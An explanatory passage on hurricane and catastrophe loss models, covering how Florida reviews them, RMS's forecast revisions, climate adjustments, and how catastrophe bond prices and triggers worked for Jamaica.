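The other factors included the models' average loss cost, house prices, income and population density. Without them, the effects of danger or wealth might look like effects of disagreement among the models. ZIP codes could still differ in ways the data don't include, such as exposure to other hazards. Heitfield therefore separated the lasting differences between ZIP codes from the changes within each one between 2019 and 2021. Some vendors made major updates to their models in those years, so disagreement grew in some places and shrank in others.

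Heitfield estimated β at 0.142 using only the changes within ZIP codes, and at 0.262 by assuming that lasting differences and recent changes had the same effect. A 10% cut in disagreement, for example from 31% to about 28%, would lower premiums by 1.5% (1 − 0.9^0.142) on the smaller estimate and by 2.7% on the larger one. On a typical 2021 premium of about $3,270, that would save roughly $50 to $90 a year.

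The $50 figure is more credible because it doesn't depend on comparing places that may differ in other ways. But it rests on only two years, and the study counts all seven models equally although some have many more users than others. If a popular model raised its estimate for one town, premiums and disagreement between models could both rise there, even if insurers ignored the other six models. A longer study would include more updates, which would give more chances to separate these effects. Brookings' *Pricing climate risk* (2026) examines hurricane risk and Florida premiums over nearly two decades.

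Disagreement between models could raise premiums because insurers dislike uncertainty. An insurer that doesn't know which model is right may charge enough to cover the highest estimate. Disagreement could also help insurers get the regulator to approve higher rates. Suppose the regulator lets an insurer charge 20% more than its modelled loss. For the $400,000 house, an insurer that used the average of the seven estimates could charge $2,040, but one that chose the highest could charge $2,940.

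Heitfield worked out when each explanation would apply:

| What limits the premium | Effect of more disagreement if insurers use their best estimate | Effect if insurers plan for the worst plausible model |
|---|---|---|
| No effective limit | None | Higher premiums |
| The regulator's own model | None | None |
| A model the insurer chooses | Higher premiums | Higher premiums |

In practice Florida's regulator probably considers both its own model and the insurer's. Heitfield's data can't separate the two explanations, so the study is not direct evidence that insurers pick the model that suits them. But an insurer could gain by using a pessimistic model to set its rates and an optimistic one to calculate its capital, where a lower modelled loss reduces the US catastrophe charge.

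Competition between insurers with different models can also raise prices. Suppose half the houses in a town have an expected loss of $500 a year and half have $1,500. An insurer with a crude model can't tell them apart and charges everyone $1,000. A competitor with a better model covers the safer houses for $600, leaving the first insurer with the riskier ones, on which it loses an average of $500 each a year. In *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?*, Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues found that wildfire insurers with simpler methods charged relatively high prices in high-risk areas or stayed out of them.

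### How Florida reviews a model

Florida's legislature created its model commission in 1995 partly to settle disputes between actuaries over how to project hurricane losses. The commission adopted its first standards for computer models in June 1996 and now revises its hurricane standards every two years. A review under the 2025 standards, as the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology describes it, has six main steps:

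1. The modelling firm submits a document explaining how its model meets each standard. The standards fall into six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability, actuarial and computing.
2. The firm fills in forms with the model's results, including hurricane landfall rates, loss costs by ZIP code and losses at long return periods.
3. The commission lists any missing documents, which the firm must supply by a deadline, and any technical issues that it wants examined.
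4. A professional team of meteorologists, statisticians, engineers, actuaries and computer scientists visits the firm. It inspects the code and data and watches the model run, so that the firm can't secretly adjust the model just to produce the desired results.
5. The firm presents its trade secrets to the commission in a closed meeting. It hands out numbered paper copies and collects them before anyone leaves the room.
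6. The commission votes in public. A model that fails any one standard fails the review, though the firm can appeal.

The Florida statute *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology* requires insurers to use an accepted model without adjusting its results when they ask the state to approve their rates. This prevents insurers from raising a model's loss estimates to justify higher premiums, but not from choosing the accepted model with the highest estimates.

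Florida's regulators use the public hurricane model as a partial check when they review insurers' proposed rates. If an insurer's modelled loss is 50% above the public model's, the regulator can ask why. The public model's builders have no commercial reason to favour high or low estimates, but they use the same storm record as everyone else and make their own judgements. The comparison can therefore show that an insurer's estimate is unusual, but not whether the insurer's model or the public one is wrong.

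### What approval certifies

Florida law has the commission judge whether models are "accurate or reliable" but doesn't define either word, so the commission defined them itself. It calls a model accurate if it meets the standards, and reliable if it gives statistically similar results each time it runs, with no inherent or known bias. It adds that accuracy can't necessarily mean an exact match with the known facts. The commission reviews each model independently of the others, so two models can both pass while estimating very different losses for the same house.

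The commission suspends a model's approval if the firm finds that the software its clients are running gives a loss cost more than 1% different from the approved version's in any ZIP code. Yet the loss costs from approved models typically differ from one another by about 30%. The commission can check very precisely whether a firm is selling the model it submitted, but it has no comparable way to check whether the loss cost is right.

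Approval is therefore good evidence that a firm has documented its methods, that its software carries them out and that outside experts found them reasonable. This matters because a coding error or an implausible damage curve could affect thousands of premiums. But approval is weak evidence that a particular loss estimate is accurate. If two approved models estimate the average loss for the same house at $950 and $2,450, at least one is far from the true figure.

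Under its standards, the commission compares models with the landfall record and with the losses from known hurricanes. In 1999 Pielke and colleagues objected that its tests at that time did not systematically compare modelled losses with the long-term historical record. Even a thorough comparison would do little to settle disputes over the 100-year loss.

*The Prediction Racket* (Weinkle, 2013) studied how Florida set insurance rates from 2002 to 2011 and concluded that nobody had a way to judge the models' scientific quality. People on each side of a dispute over rates could therefore use models to support the rate they already wanted. The commission's approval can't end such a dispute if each side has an approved model.

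The commission was also short of experts. Its 2025 report lists five of its twelve seats as vacant, those for a meteorologist, a statistician, a computer scientist, an expert in insurance finance and an actuary from the industry. It had exactly the seven members it needs for a quorum, so a single absence would have prevented a vote. Its professional team still included three meteorologists and two statisticians, so the technical inspections did not lack expertise, but the voting members had less expertise of their own to question the team's conclusions. The commission expects to vote on models under the 2025 standards between May and July 2027.

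### When many insurers use the same model

Florida had accepted six hurricane models under its previous standards, but a few vendors have long dominated the wider market. Suppose ten insurers each hold enough capital for the 200-year loss their model estimates. A severe storm might bankrupt two or three of the insurers if they use ten models with different errors, but it could bankrupt all ten if they share one model that understates losses by 40%. Reinsurers and rating agencies that rely on the same model might not notice the problem beforehand.

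When a vendor revises a popular model, the change can also affect the whole market. Insurance Journal reported that some people in the industry expected a 2011 RMS update to make insurers and reinsurers revise their rates and the risks they accepted.

Using several models is expensive if each one needs its own software. In the early 2010s a group of insurers, reinsurers and brokers set up the Oasis Loss Modelling Framework, a non-profit in London, to reduce this cost. Oasis publishes open-source software that calculates insured losses for any model in its format. A university or small firm can supply the simulated events and damage curves without writing a financial module. An insurer can also run two models through the same financial calculation, so that any difference in the results comes from the hazard or damage parts of the models. Although the platform is open, developers can keep their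 event sets and damage curves private.

Insurers also need to describe the buildings they insure in a format that every model can use. Vendors traditionally used their own formats for exposure data, and an insurer that converts its file from one to another may lose details or put a building in the wrong category. Two models might then give different results for the same house because its description differed between the files. Oasis supports a shared format, Open Exposure Data, that avoids much of this conversion.

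An insurer with results from several models can blend them. Blending reduces the errors specific to each model, but not those they share. Suppose each model has an independent error with a standard deviation of 30%, and all of them also share an error of the same size. The total error of one model has a standard deviation of 42%. Averaging seven models reduces it to 32%, and adding more models cannot bring it below 30%.

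How an insurer blends models matters for rare losses. If one model gives a $1 billion loss a return period of 50 years and another gives it 250 years, averaging the return periods produces 150 years. Averaging the annual frequencies, 2% and 0.4%, produces 1.2%, or once in 83 years. An insurer that wants its premium to match the average of the two models' expected annual losses, $12 million, should average the frequencies. If it used the 150-year figure, it would collect only $6.7 million a year.

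A simple average can also give too much weight to a doubtful model. The three Florida flood models average $1.39 per $1,000 of property, about 30% less than the average without KCC's model. Florida's law expressly allows insurers to use a straight average of models for flood rates, but has no such provision for hurricane rates. Heitfield suggests that regulators could require blended estimates, which would give insurers less freedom to choose a favourable model. Regulators would still have to decide which models to include and how much weight to give each.

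European regulators expect insurers to make and defend such decisions themselves. Under Solvency II, an insurer that uses its own model to calculate its capital remains responsible for any part it bought from a vendor. It has to understand the model's assumptions, test the results against its own experience and allow for important losses the model leaves out. Insurers call the result their "own view of risk". An insurer might raise a vendor's estimate of flood losses because its own claims have been higher, or add an allowance for smoke damage.

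This is almost the opposite of Florida's rule against adjusting an approved model. The difference makes some sense, because Florida wants to stop insurers from inflating the losses they use to justify premiums, while capital regulators worry more that insurers will trust a vendor's low figure. But an insurer that can adjust a model can also lower its loss estimates to hold less capital. An insurer's own view of risk is a safeguard only if the insurer has to record its reasons and someone independent reviews them.

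### Should vendors open their models?

Outside researchers can find problems that a vendor has missed or has no reason to publicise. First Street, whose flood data appear on property websites such as Zillow, has published more about its methods than most of its competitors, so Dusseau and colleagues could calculate that its model predicts flooding at 1.09% of properties in an average year. Federal flood insurance claims imply a rate of only 0.79%, even though the federal programme covers riskier houses. They concluded that First Street probably overstates flood losses. Few outsiders could check a model this way if its vendor published almost nothing.

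Homeowners also have a claim to know how a model works if it affects their premiums. Florida's public models show that modellers can describe their methods openly and still meet the commission's standards.

Vendors object that competitors could copy work that took years to develop. According to the Florida commission, vendors refused for this reason to reveal trade secrets in its public meetings but were willing to reveal all of them in confidence. If vendors couldn't protect their work, they might invest less in improving it. Some also use insurance claims or other data under contracts that forbid them to publish it. If every firm copied the most respected open model, their estimates would converge even though no one had learned more about hurricanes.

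Publishing a model's results while keeping its code private avoids most of these objections. Heitfield measured how much the seven hurricane models disagreed without using any vendor's code, because Florida had required each firm to report losses for the same types of house. Other regulators could ask for similar reports for other perils. Researchers would still need to examine a model's software to explain some of its results. Dusseau and colleagues could not work out why First Street's losses for Delaware and South Carolina were so much higher than other models', and wrote that they would have had to investigate each model's software to find out.

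## Model revisions and a changing climate

When a new version of a model raises the estimated loss on the same houses by 50%, at least one of the two versions was badly wrong. Revisions are therefore evidence about a model's accuracy that insurers can get without waiting for a disaster. RMS made two large revisions to its hurricane model. In 2006 it replaced the long-run frequency of hurricanes with a five-year forecast, and in 2011 it changed its estimate of how quickly hurricanes weaken over land.

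### RMS's five-year forecasts

Hurricane models had always used the average hurricane frequency over a century or more. After the 2004 and 2005 seasons, which included Katrina, RMS decided that this average was too low for the years ahead. The Atlantic had been more active since 1995, and RMS told its critics that this would last at least another ten years, according to Claims Journal's *RMS Defends ‘Near Term’ Hurricane Model, Denies Collusion* (2007).

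*Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010) describes the October 2005 meeting in a Bermuda hotel that produced the new frequencies. RMS asked four hurricane scientists how many storms would form from 2006 to 2010 and how many would reach land. Their estimates differed, but all were above the historical average, and RMS took the mean. The expected number of major hurricanes (Category 3 or above) striking the United States rose from 0.63 to 0.90 a year. One of the four scientists, James Elsner, later told St. John that "we were just winging it", although RMS had suggested that the meeting was a formal, structured debate.

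In 2008 RMS tried a more formal method. It gave seven experts 30 tiddlywinks each to divide among 39 statistical models, according to how much they trusted each one. The result was 0.8 major hurricanes a year. Pielke, who was one of the seven, then ranked the models with a random number generator and got nearly the same answer. This suggests that the experts' opinions hardly affected the forecast, though it doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. RMS's choice of the 39 models probably mattered more. By late 2010 the firm had stopped using experts and was weighting the models by how well they fitted past data.

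The forecasts raised estimated losses. For 2008 to 2012, RMS put average annual losses 40% above the long-run figure in Florida, the Gulf and the Southeast, and 25% to 30% above it farther north, according to Claims Journal (2007). The rating agency A.M. Best began using the forecast to test whether insurers could survive two 100-year hurricanes in a row. St. John reports that the industry would have needed another $82 billion to pass, about twice what Katrina cost insurers.

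The $82 billion depends on A.M. Best's severe test as well as on RMS's forecast, and St. John doesn't show the calculation behind it. It also differs from the cost of Katrina's claims, which insurers had to pay out. They would still own the extra capital after a quiet year, and they could reduce the amount they needed by buying reinsurance or dropping customers.

Many did both. State Farm added $1.5 billion to its estimate of potential hurricane losses and bought more reinsurance from its parent company, which St. John links to a 47% rate increase in Florida. Prices also rose for reasons other than the forecast. In another of St. John's articles, collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Paige St. John*, Bermuda reinsurers describe holding back cover in 2006 to sell it later for more.

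Florida's commission never approved the forecast. RMS submitted it in 2007 but withdrew it after learning that the reviewers planned to reject it. Insurers therefore couldn't use it directly to justify their rates. Reinsurers needed no such approval, so the forecast could still affect homeowners' premiums through the price of reinsurance.

### How the forecasts performed

In Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co*, Clark's new firm compares forecast and actual losses for 2006 to 2010. Combining its figures with landfall rates from Pielke gives these five-year totals:

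| | RMS forecast | Long-run average | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hurricane landfalls | 10.5 | 7.5 | 4 |
| Major hurricane landfalls | 4.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Insured losses | $67 billion | $50 billion | $15 billion |

The long-run average was closer on every measure but also much too high. If hurricanes strike independently and at a constant rate, the chance of four or fewer landfalls was about 2% under RMS's forecast and 13% under the long-run average. Exactly four landfalls were about five times as likely under the long-run average. The landfall count is fairly good evidence against the forecast, though someone with strong prior reasons to believe the forecast could reasonably have kept some confidence in it. The losses are weaker evidence, because a single storm hitting a large city could have reversed the result.

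In 2009, Pielke argued in *United States hurricane landfalls and damages* that it would take decades to find out whether any such forecast was better than the average. One set of 20 models gave landfall rates from 8% below the average to 43% above it. With so many forecasts, some will beat the average by luck. Pielke compared this to a tipster who sends football predictions to 65,536 people, telling half that one team will win and half that the other will. Each week, the tipster writes again only to those who got the correct prediction. After eight weeks, 256 people have seen eight correct predictions in a row and may be willing to pay for the ninth.

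RMS defended its current method in InsuranceERM's *RMS responds to AIR's attack on hurricane risk modelling*. It had applied the method to successive five-year periods over the previous 50 years, and the method had predicted landfalls better than the long-run average. But 50 years contain only ten separate five-year periods. The modellers also already knew how many hurricanes had struck in each, so a forecast published in advance is a better test.

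RMS published another notable forecast in 2017. By then it was combining 13 statistical models based on three theories. Some models were based on the theory that busy and quiet hurricane periods are natural cycles, some on sea surface temperatures, and others on the theory that the 1970s and 1980s were quiet because of air pollution that was unlikely to return. The models based on cycles suggested that a quiet period had begun, and they had the best record in RMS's tests. The combined forecast for 2017 to 2021 was 1% below the long-run average for all hurricanes and 6% below it for major ones. According to RMS (2017), this lowered the estimated average annual loss by 16% from the previous forecast, and the estimated 250-year loss by 8%.

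Fifteen hurricanes then struck the US mainland in those five years, compared with the seven to nine that the long-run average would suggest. RMS had forecast too many landfalls for the earlier, quiet period, and this time it forecast too few. The long-run average did about as badly as RMS this time, since the two forecasts were almost the same.

The forecast was also very sensitive to new storms. After the 2017 season, RMS (2018) calculated that one major US landfall in 2018 would move its next forecast from below the average to slightly above it. RMS published the calculation so that clients could anticipate the next revision. Hurricane Michael struck Florida in October 2018. The firm, now Moody's RMS, raised the forecast again in 2021 and says five-year rates are still its default.

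### Version 11

RMS's 2011 revision, version 11, introduced new event rates, a new wind field, new damage curves based on claims from the 2004, 2005 and 2008 hurricanes, and a new storm surge model (Liberty Mutual Reinsurance, 2012).

The most disputed change concerned how hurricanes weaken after landfall. A hurricane draws its energy from warm water, so over land the pressure at its centre rises and its winds weaken, which modellers call "inland filling". RMS had last updated its hazard module in 2003, and since then its database of wind observations had grown from about 12,000 to 21,000, according to RMS (2011). The new data and simulations showed that the rate of filling depended on as many as eight storm characteristics. PropertyCasualty360's *A Refined Approach to Modeling U.S. Hurricane Risk* (2011) names size and forward speed as key factors. A hurricane also weakens more slowly while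 part of its wind field is still over the sea, and generally faster when it crosses rough terrain.

In version 11, many hurricanes stayed strong farther inland, and deductibles magnified the effect on insured losses there. For an inland house with a $6,000 deductible, stronger winds that raise the damage from $12,000 to $18,000 double the insured loss from $6,000 to $12,000.

The size of the change therefore depended on where an insurer's policies were:

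| Policies | Change in modelled loss |
|---|---|
| All of Florida, expected loss | +6.5% |
| All of Louisiana, average annual wind loss | +50% |
| Groups of policies that RMS analysed | +20% to +100% |
| Texas and the Gulf | +50% to +150% |
| Most extreme cases | −50% to +300% |

The Florida figure comes from Insurance Journal's *Florida Approves RMS Hurricane Model* (2011), which also reports that estimated wind risk fell in some coastal places, including Miami-Dade County. The Louisiana figure comes from the minutes of a state insurance commission, LPCIC (2011). PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Cat Model Revision Ignites a Windstorm* (2011) gives the range for the policies RMS analysed, and Leader's Edge (2011) gives the last two rows.

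AIR's chief executive, Ming Lee, told Insurance Journal that a dramatic change between versions should be a red flag. He said AIR's data included 65 events since 1900 with significant inland losses, and that its model had always allowed for them. If so, part of RMS's increase may have corrected an omission in its earlier model. But Lee was defending a competing product, and a model can also stay stable because its builders are slow to use new data.

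Version 13 generally lowered the estimates again, according to Insurance Insider's *RMS v13 lifts Florida long-term hurricane risk amid overall fall*. A firm that learns from new data will sometimes raise its estimates and sometimes lower them, but it shouldn't often have to undo its last revision. RMS partly reversed its increases after both 2006 and 2011, which suggests that it overreacted, although two cases are too few to be sure.

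Other vendors' estimates changed a lot too. *Cat Model Mayhem* (Pielke, 2012) reports Weinkle's finding that the probability of a Category 5 hurricane striking Florida had doubled in several models since their previous filings with the state. Only two such storms had struck Florida since 1900, so the historical record was consistent with both the old and new probabilities.

### Model change risk

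Model change risk is the chance that a new version of a model will change the estimated loss on the same policies. A new version can increase the capital an insurer needs by more than a disaster would cost it. Suppose an insurer holds $600 million of capital, equal to its 200-year loss in the earlier five-event example. If a new version raises every modelled loss by 50%, the 200-year loss becomes $900 million, and the insurer needs another $300 million. Event D, which happens about once every 50 years, would cost it $100 million.

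Investors in catastrophe bonds face the same risk. In April 2011 the rating agency Standard & Poor's warned that it might downgrade 16 bonds because of version 11. It downgraded six in early July, according to Insurance Journal's *S&P Downgrades 6 Cat Bonds; Removes 10 from Negative CreditWatch* (2011), and another five later that month, according to Artemis (2011). No hurricane had struck the United States in the meantime. RMS also lost business. According to Artemis, it had modelled more hurricane bonds than any other firm, but it modelled none in the year or so after the release and then went back to long-run frequencies for bonds.

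The effect on reinsurance was smaller than many people had expected. The head of the Insurance Information Institute said that version 11 "wasn't the driving factor" when insurers renewed their reinsurance in January 2012, according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Version 11.0 Impact on Jan. 1 Renewal Rates Noticeable* (2012). Leader's Edge reports that some insurers were initially cautious about adopting version 11. An insurer that already blends several models, or adjusts a vendor's figures, has less reason to change how much reinsurance it buys when one vendor revises its model. In 2006, by contrast, A.M. Best built the new forecast into its test, so insurers could not easily ignore it.

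Lee argued that small, regular updates were better than a large one every five years or so. They would at least give insurers time to raise capital, but they would not reduce the total change if the old estimate was badly wrong. Gao also notes that a major model can take more than two years to build.

### Adjusting a model for a changing climate

With its forecasts, RMS was trying to account for a non-stationary hazard, one whose frequency or severity changes over time, which makes past records a poor guide to current risk. If the number of damaging storms in a region rose steadily from 10 a year to 20, the average over the whole record would be 15, a quarter below the current figure. Modellers have several ways to adjust for this.

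The simplest way to adjust a model is to reweight its event set, which means keeping the same simulated storms but changing their annual rates. RMS does this with its five-year forecasts. It estimates the number of landfalls, divides them among stretches of coast, and then assigns the new rates to individual events, as a diagram published by the Casualty Actuarial Society (2013) shows.

Suppose that a warmer climate doubles the rate of event A, the largest in the five-event example, from 0.002 to 0.004 a year:

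| Loss of at least | Original rate | Original return period | New rate | New return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 million | 0.002 | 500 years | 0.004 | 250 years |
| $600 million | 0.005 | 200 years | 0.007 | 143 years |
| $400 million | 0.010 | 100 years | 0.012 | 84 years |
| $100 million | 0.030 | 34 years | 0.032 | 32 years |
| $20 million | 0.100 | 10.5 years | 0.102 | 10.3 years |

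The 200-year loss now lies between $600 million and $1,000 million. This stepped curve, read strictly, still gives $600 million. A straight line between the two points, which approximates the smoother curve of a real event set, gives about $865 million, an increase of 44%. The average annual loss rises by only 22%, from $9.2 million to $11.2 million. Rare events can affect an insurer's capital much more than its premiums.

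Modellers can also increase the intensity of the storms in the event set. Unlike reweighting, this can produce a storm stronger than any in the original set. Damage usually rises faster than wind speed. If a gust of 120 miles per hour causes damage of 10% of a house's value and a gust of 126 miles per hour causes 13%, winds that are 5% faster cause 30% more damage.

For coastal flooding, modellers can raise the sea level before they simulate the surge. The sea has risen about 20 centimetres since 1901, so a surge that once would have peaked 10 centimetres below the top of a sea wall would now flow over it. This is one of the better-supported adjustments, because tide gauges have measured the rise directly.

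Modellers can also detrend the historical record. They estimate how much a hazard or its losses have changed, then scale the older years to present conditions. For losses, they first need to normalise the record for growth in property, or they will attribute the effect of that growth to worse weather. They may also find a false trend if the record is short and starts in a quiet period.

Another option is to condition the model on a particular climate, for example by using only past years when the Atlantic was warm. But discarding half the record raises the statistical error by about 40%, and RMS objects that this method also can't anticipate conditions that have never occurred. *North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21* (Waters, 2021) describes a separate RMS model that estimates hurricane losses up to 2100 under several greenhouse gas scenarios. These estimates may help someone decide where to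 build, but most home insurance lasts only a year, so an insurer setting premiums mainly needs to know today's risk.

### Which hazards have changed

An adjustment is easier to justify if the hazard has a trend that scientists can detect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reviewed the evidence in 2021:

| Hazard | Observed trend |
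|---|---|
| Extreme heat | More frequent and intense in most land regions |
| Heavy rain | More frequent and intense in most places with good records |
| River floods | No consistent trend worldwide |
| Fire weather | More common in some regions, including parts of the United States |
| Tropical cyclones | A larger share reaching Category 3 or above, but no clear long-term trend in their number |
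| Hail and tornadoes | Too little reliable data to establish a trend |

Pielke found no trend since 1900 in the number or intensity of hurricanes that strike the United States. More storms had formed in the Atlantic as a whole, but the increase was in the east, far from the American coast. Landfalls also vary so much that recent seasons are weak evidence of a trend. Moody's *2025 North Atlantic Hurricane Season* (2025) reports that five hurricanes struck the United States in 2024, for only the seventh time on record. None struck the mainland in 2025, although four of that year's five Atlantic hurricanes reached Category 4 or 5. St. George and Done (2026) ask whether this near absence of moderate hurricanes is part of a trend, but one season is too little data to tell.

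A change too small to detect still seems to matter to insurers, although Pielke argues that such a change has little practical significance. If the landfall rate rose by 20%, from 1.5 to 1.8 a year, 30 years would bring about 54 landfalls instead of 45. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about seven, so researchers could easily miss the increase. Insurers would still pay about 20% more in claims on average.

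Researchers also disagree about how much of the rise in losses comes from growth in the amount of property exposed to storms. Pielke's normalised US hurricane damage was $592 billion for 1901 to 1954 and $554 billion for 1955 to 2008, which suggests that this growth explains the whole increase. In 2019, Grinsted, Ditlevsen and Christensen instead expressed each storm's damage as the area it would have had to destroy completely to cause the same loss. By that measure the most damaging storms had become more frequent, and the researchers attributed this to global warming.

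Both methods depend on estimates of what stood in each storm's path a century ago. Stronger building codes could also have reduced damage enough to hide a real increase in the hazard in Pielke's comparison. There is good evidence that growth in exposure explains most of the rise in unadjusted hurricane losses, but much weaker evidence that climate change has contributed nothing.

The question is harder still for thunderstorms. Their insured losses in the United States have exceeded $50 billion a year for three years, according to *Moody's RMS launches new North America severe convective storm models* (Wells, 2025). More houses and more expensive roofs would raise these losses even if hail were no more common, and hail records depend partly on whether anyone was there to report it. If an insurer attributes the whole rise to changing weather and also adds the new houses and higher repair costs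 to its files, it will count part of the rise twice.

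## Catastrophe bond prices and payout triggers

A catastrophe bond lets an insurer or government buy protection from investors instead of from a reinsurer. Investors lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs, so the interest they demand depends partly on how likely they think the disaster is. A bond's price could therefore serve as a check on a catastrophe model by people with money at stake, but investors usually start from the model's own estimate and also want extra interest for taking the risk.

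### How the bonds work

The sponsor is the insurer or government that buys the protection. A typical bond works as follows:

1. The sponsor sets up a special-purpose company, which exists only to issue the bond.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the company holds their money, the principal, in safe assets as collateral.
3. The sponsor pays the company a premium. Investors receive this premium and the interest on the collateral as their coupon.
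4. If a disaster meets the condition in the contract, called the trigger, the company pays some or all of the collateral to the sponsor, and investors lose that amount.
5. If no such disaster occurs, investors get their principal back when the bond matures, usually after three to five years.

The sponsor doesn't have to worry that investors will fail to pay, because the company that issued the bond already holds the money. But each bond needs its own collateral, whereas a reinsurer can back several risks with the same capital. This makes the cover expensive, as Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

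Jamaica has sponsored three hurricane bonds through the World Bank, which issues them itself, so they need no special-purpose company. The second provided $150 million of cover for four hurricane seasons, and investors received a benchmark interest rate plus 0.19% and a "risk margin" of 7% a year (World Bank, 2024). According to Artemis, Jamaica paid the risk margin, $10.5 million a year, and the Bank paid the rest.

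### What a price reveals

The spread is the part of the coupon above the benchmark interest rate. For Jamaica's bonds it consists almost entirely of the risk margin, which has two parts:

risk margin = modelled expected loss + risk premium

The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) gives the figures for the bond of May 2026, which provides $200 million of cover:

| | Share of principal per year | Amount per year |
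|---|---|---|
| Risk margin | 6.75% | $13.5 million |
| Modelled expected loss | 2.48% | $5.0 million |
| Risk premium | 4.27% | $8.5 million |

The expected loss comes from a Moody's RMS model, which gives a 3.86% annual chance of some payout and a 1.08% chance of a full one. Full payouts therefore account for 1.08 percentage points of the expected loss, and partial payouts, which average about half the principal, account for the other 1.40.

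Investors usually describe the price as a multiple of the expected loss, here 6.75 ÷ 2.48, or 2.7. Someone who knew only the price would have to assume a multiple to infer the expected loss. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), which proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, cites market data that put past multiples between roughly 2 and 5. For a bond that always pays in full or not at all, a 6.75% margin would have these meanings:

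| Assumed multiple | Implied annual probability | Implied return period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4% | 30 years |
| 2.7 | 2.5% | 40 years |
| 5 | 1.35% | 74 years |

Jamaica's own multiple has changed a lot from one bond to the next. The figures for the first bond come from a World Bank case study, and Artemis reported the expected loss for the second:

| Year | Modeller | Expected loss | Risk margin | Multiple |
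|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AIR | 1.52% | 4.4% | 2.9 |
| 2024 | AIR | 1.5% | 7.0% | 4.7 |
| 2026 | Moody's RMS | 2.48% | 6.75% | 2.7 |

AIR's estimate of the risk hardly changed between 2021 and 2024, but the margin rose by 59%. Applying the 2021 multiple to the 2024 price would have suggested that the expected loss had risen to 2.4%. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond, delivering a big win* (2024) reports that costs had soared for other sponsors too, so investors had probably begun to demand more for the same risk, though they may also have come to doubt AIR's figure.

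The multiple fell in 2026, although investors in the previous bond had just lost their whole investment to a hurricane. According to World Bank (2026), demand was strong enough for the Bank to increase the size of the issue. But the Bank had also changed modellers. If AIR had modelled the new bond and estimated its expected loss at 1.5%, the multiple at the same price would have been 4.5. A change in the multiple may therefore come from a change of model, even if investors' attitude to risk is the same.

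Prices are even less informative about very rare disasters. Suppose investors won't buy any catastrophe bond with a margin below 2%. A bond with a 0.1% annual chance of a total loss and a bond with a 0.01% chance could then both pay a 2% margin, although one disaster is ten times as likely as the other.

The price also depends on the model. If investors set the price by multiplying the modeller's expected loss by 2.7, dividing the price by 2.7 only recovers the modeller's figure. If that figure is half what it should be, the price will be too low. Rating agencies can rely on the same models, as Standard & Poor's did when it downgraded bonds after RMS released version 11 of its model.

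Some investors form their own views of the risk. Specialist insurance funds bought 69% of Jamaica's 2026 bond, and these funds can run a second model or adjust the vendor's figure. A bond's price may therefore reflect some independent judgement, but an outsider can't tell how much.

### Choosing a trigger

Suppose an insurer wants a bond to pay $100 million if a hurricane costs it more than $500 million. The contract could use the insurer's actual loss. It could instead use the whole industry's loss, with a threshold of $10 billion if the insurer usually bears about 5% of the total. Or it could use a measurement, such as a central pressure of 950 millibars or lower near the main city. Then a storm with a pressure of 955 millibars hits the towns where the insurer has most of its customers:

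| Trigger | Threshold | Actual figure | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's own loss | more than $500 million | $700 million | $100 million |
| Industry loss | more than $10 billion | $9 billion | nothing |
| Central pressure | 950 millibars or lower | 955 millibars | nothing |

The insurer has the same loss in every row, but only the actual-loss trigger pays. Basis risk is the chance of such a mismatch between the payout and the buyer's loss. The mismatch can also favour the buyer, if an intense storm meets a pressure trigger but causes little damage.

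An actual-loss trigger has little basis risk, but the final loss can take years to establish. Investors also need to understand the insurer's policies and trust it to check claims carefully, since it has less reason to dispute them once investors are paying. An industry-loss trigger reduces this problem because one insurer has little effect on the industry's total loss. A measured trigger is usually the fastest to settle, and both sides can check it against public data.

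### Jamaica's bond in Hurricanes Beryl and Melissa

Jamaica's bonds use a measured trigger. The contract divides the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes and sets a central pressure threshold for each. If a storm's central pressure is below a box's threshold as the storm crosses it, the bond pays at least 30% of the principal, and more for lower pressures.

Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024, about two months after the second bond began. It crossed six boxes, according to an investment firm quoted in Insurance Journal, but its pressure was too high in all of them to trigger a payout. Artemis reported thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars for two of those boxes. Meenan calculates in *Hurricane Beryl* that the bond would have paid at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 kilometres farther north or if its pressure had been 10 millibars lower.

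Jamaica's government had declared the whole island a disaster area, and critics blamed the trigger for the bond's failure to pay. The Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica’s World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay despite devastation* (2024) raised "grave questions" about the design of such bonds, but acknowledged that they cost more if they pay out more often.

Meenan argues the trigger worked as intended. Jamaica's Ministry of Finance described the bond as protection against a Category 5 or very intense Category 4 hurricane making landfall. In AIR's model, the bond had a 2.34% chance of paying in any year, or about once in 43 years, while Beryl was only the fifth most damaging storm in 25 years relative to the size of the economy. Beryl cost the government an estimated $85 million to $200 million. Jamaica received $26.9 million from a regional insurance facility and could have drawn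 on a $207 million credit line.

The case against the trigger is weak because Jamaica had bought the bond for its worst disasters, and Beryl wasn't one of them. A homeowner who accepts a large deductible makes a similar choice. The ranking of storms is rough, though, as Meenan acknowledges, and the credit line would have left Jamaica with a loan to repay.

Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025 and crossed the boxes with a central pressure of 892 millibars, Artemis reported. Nine days after landfall, AIR confirmed that Jamaica, which had paid roughly $16 million in premiums, would receive the full $150 million. The bond was the first weather-related one to pay out in full since Hurricane Ian in 2022, according to Insurance Journal's *Jamaica Catastrophe Bond Headed for Full Payout After Hurricane, World Bank Says* (2025).

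The trigger worked well, but the payout was small compared with the damage. World Bank (2025) put the physical damage at $8.8 billion, or 41% of Jamaica's annual economic output. The bond covered 1.7% of this. The regional facility paid another $92 million, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica Preparedness Delivers After Devastating Hurricane* (2025). A more accurate trigger couldn't have covered the rest of the damage, because Jamaica had bought only $150 million of cover.

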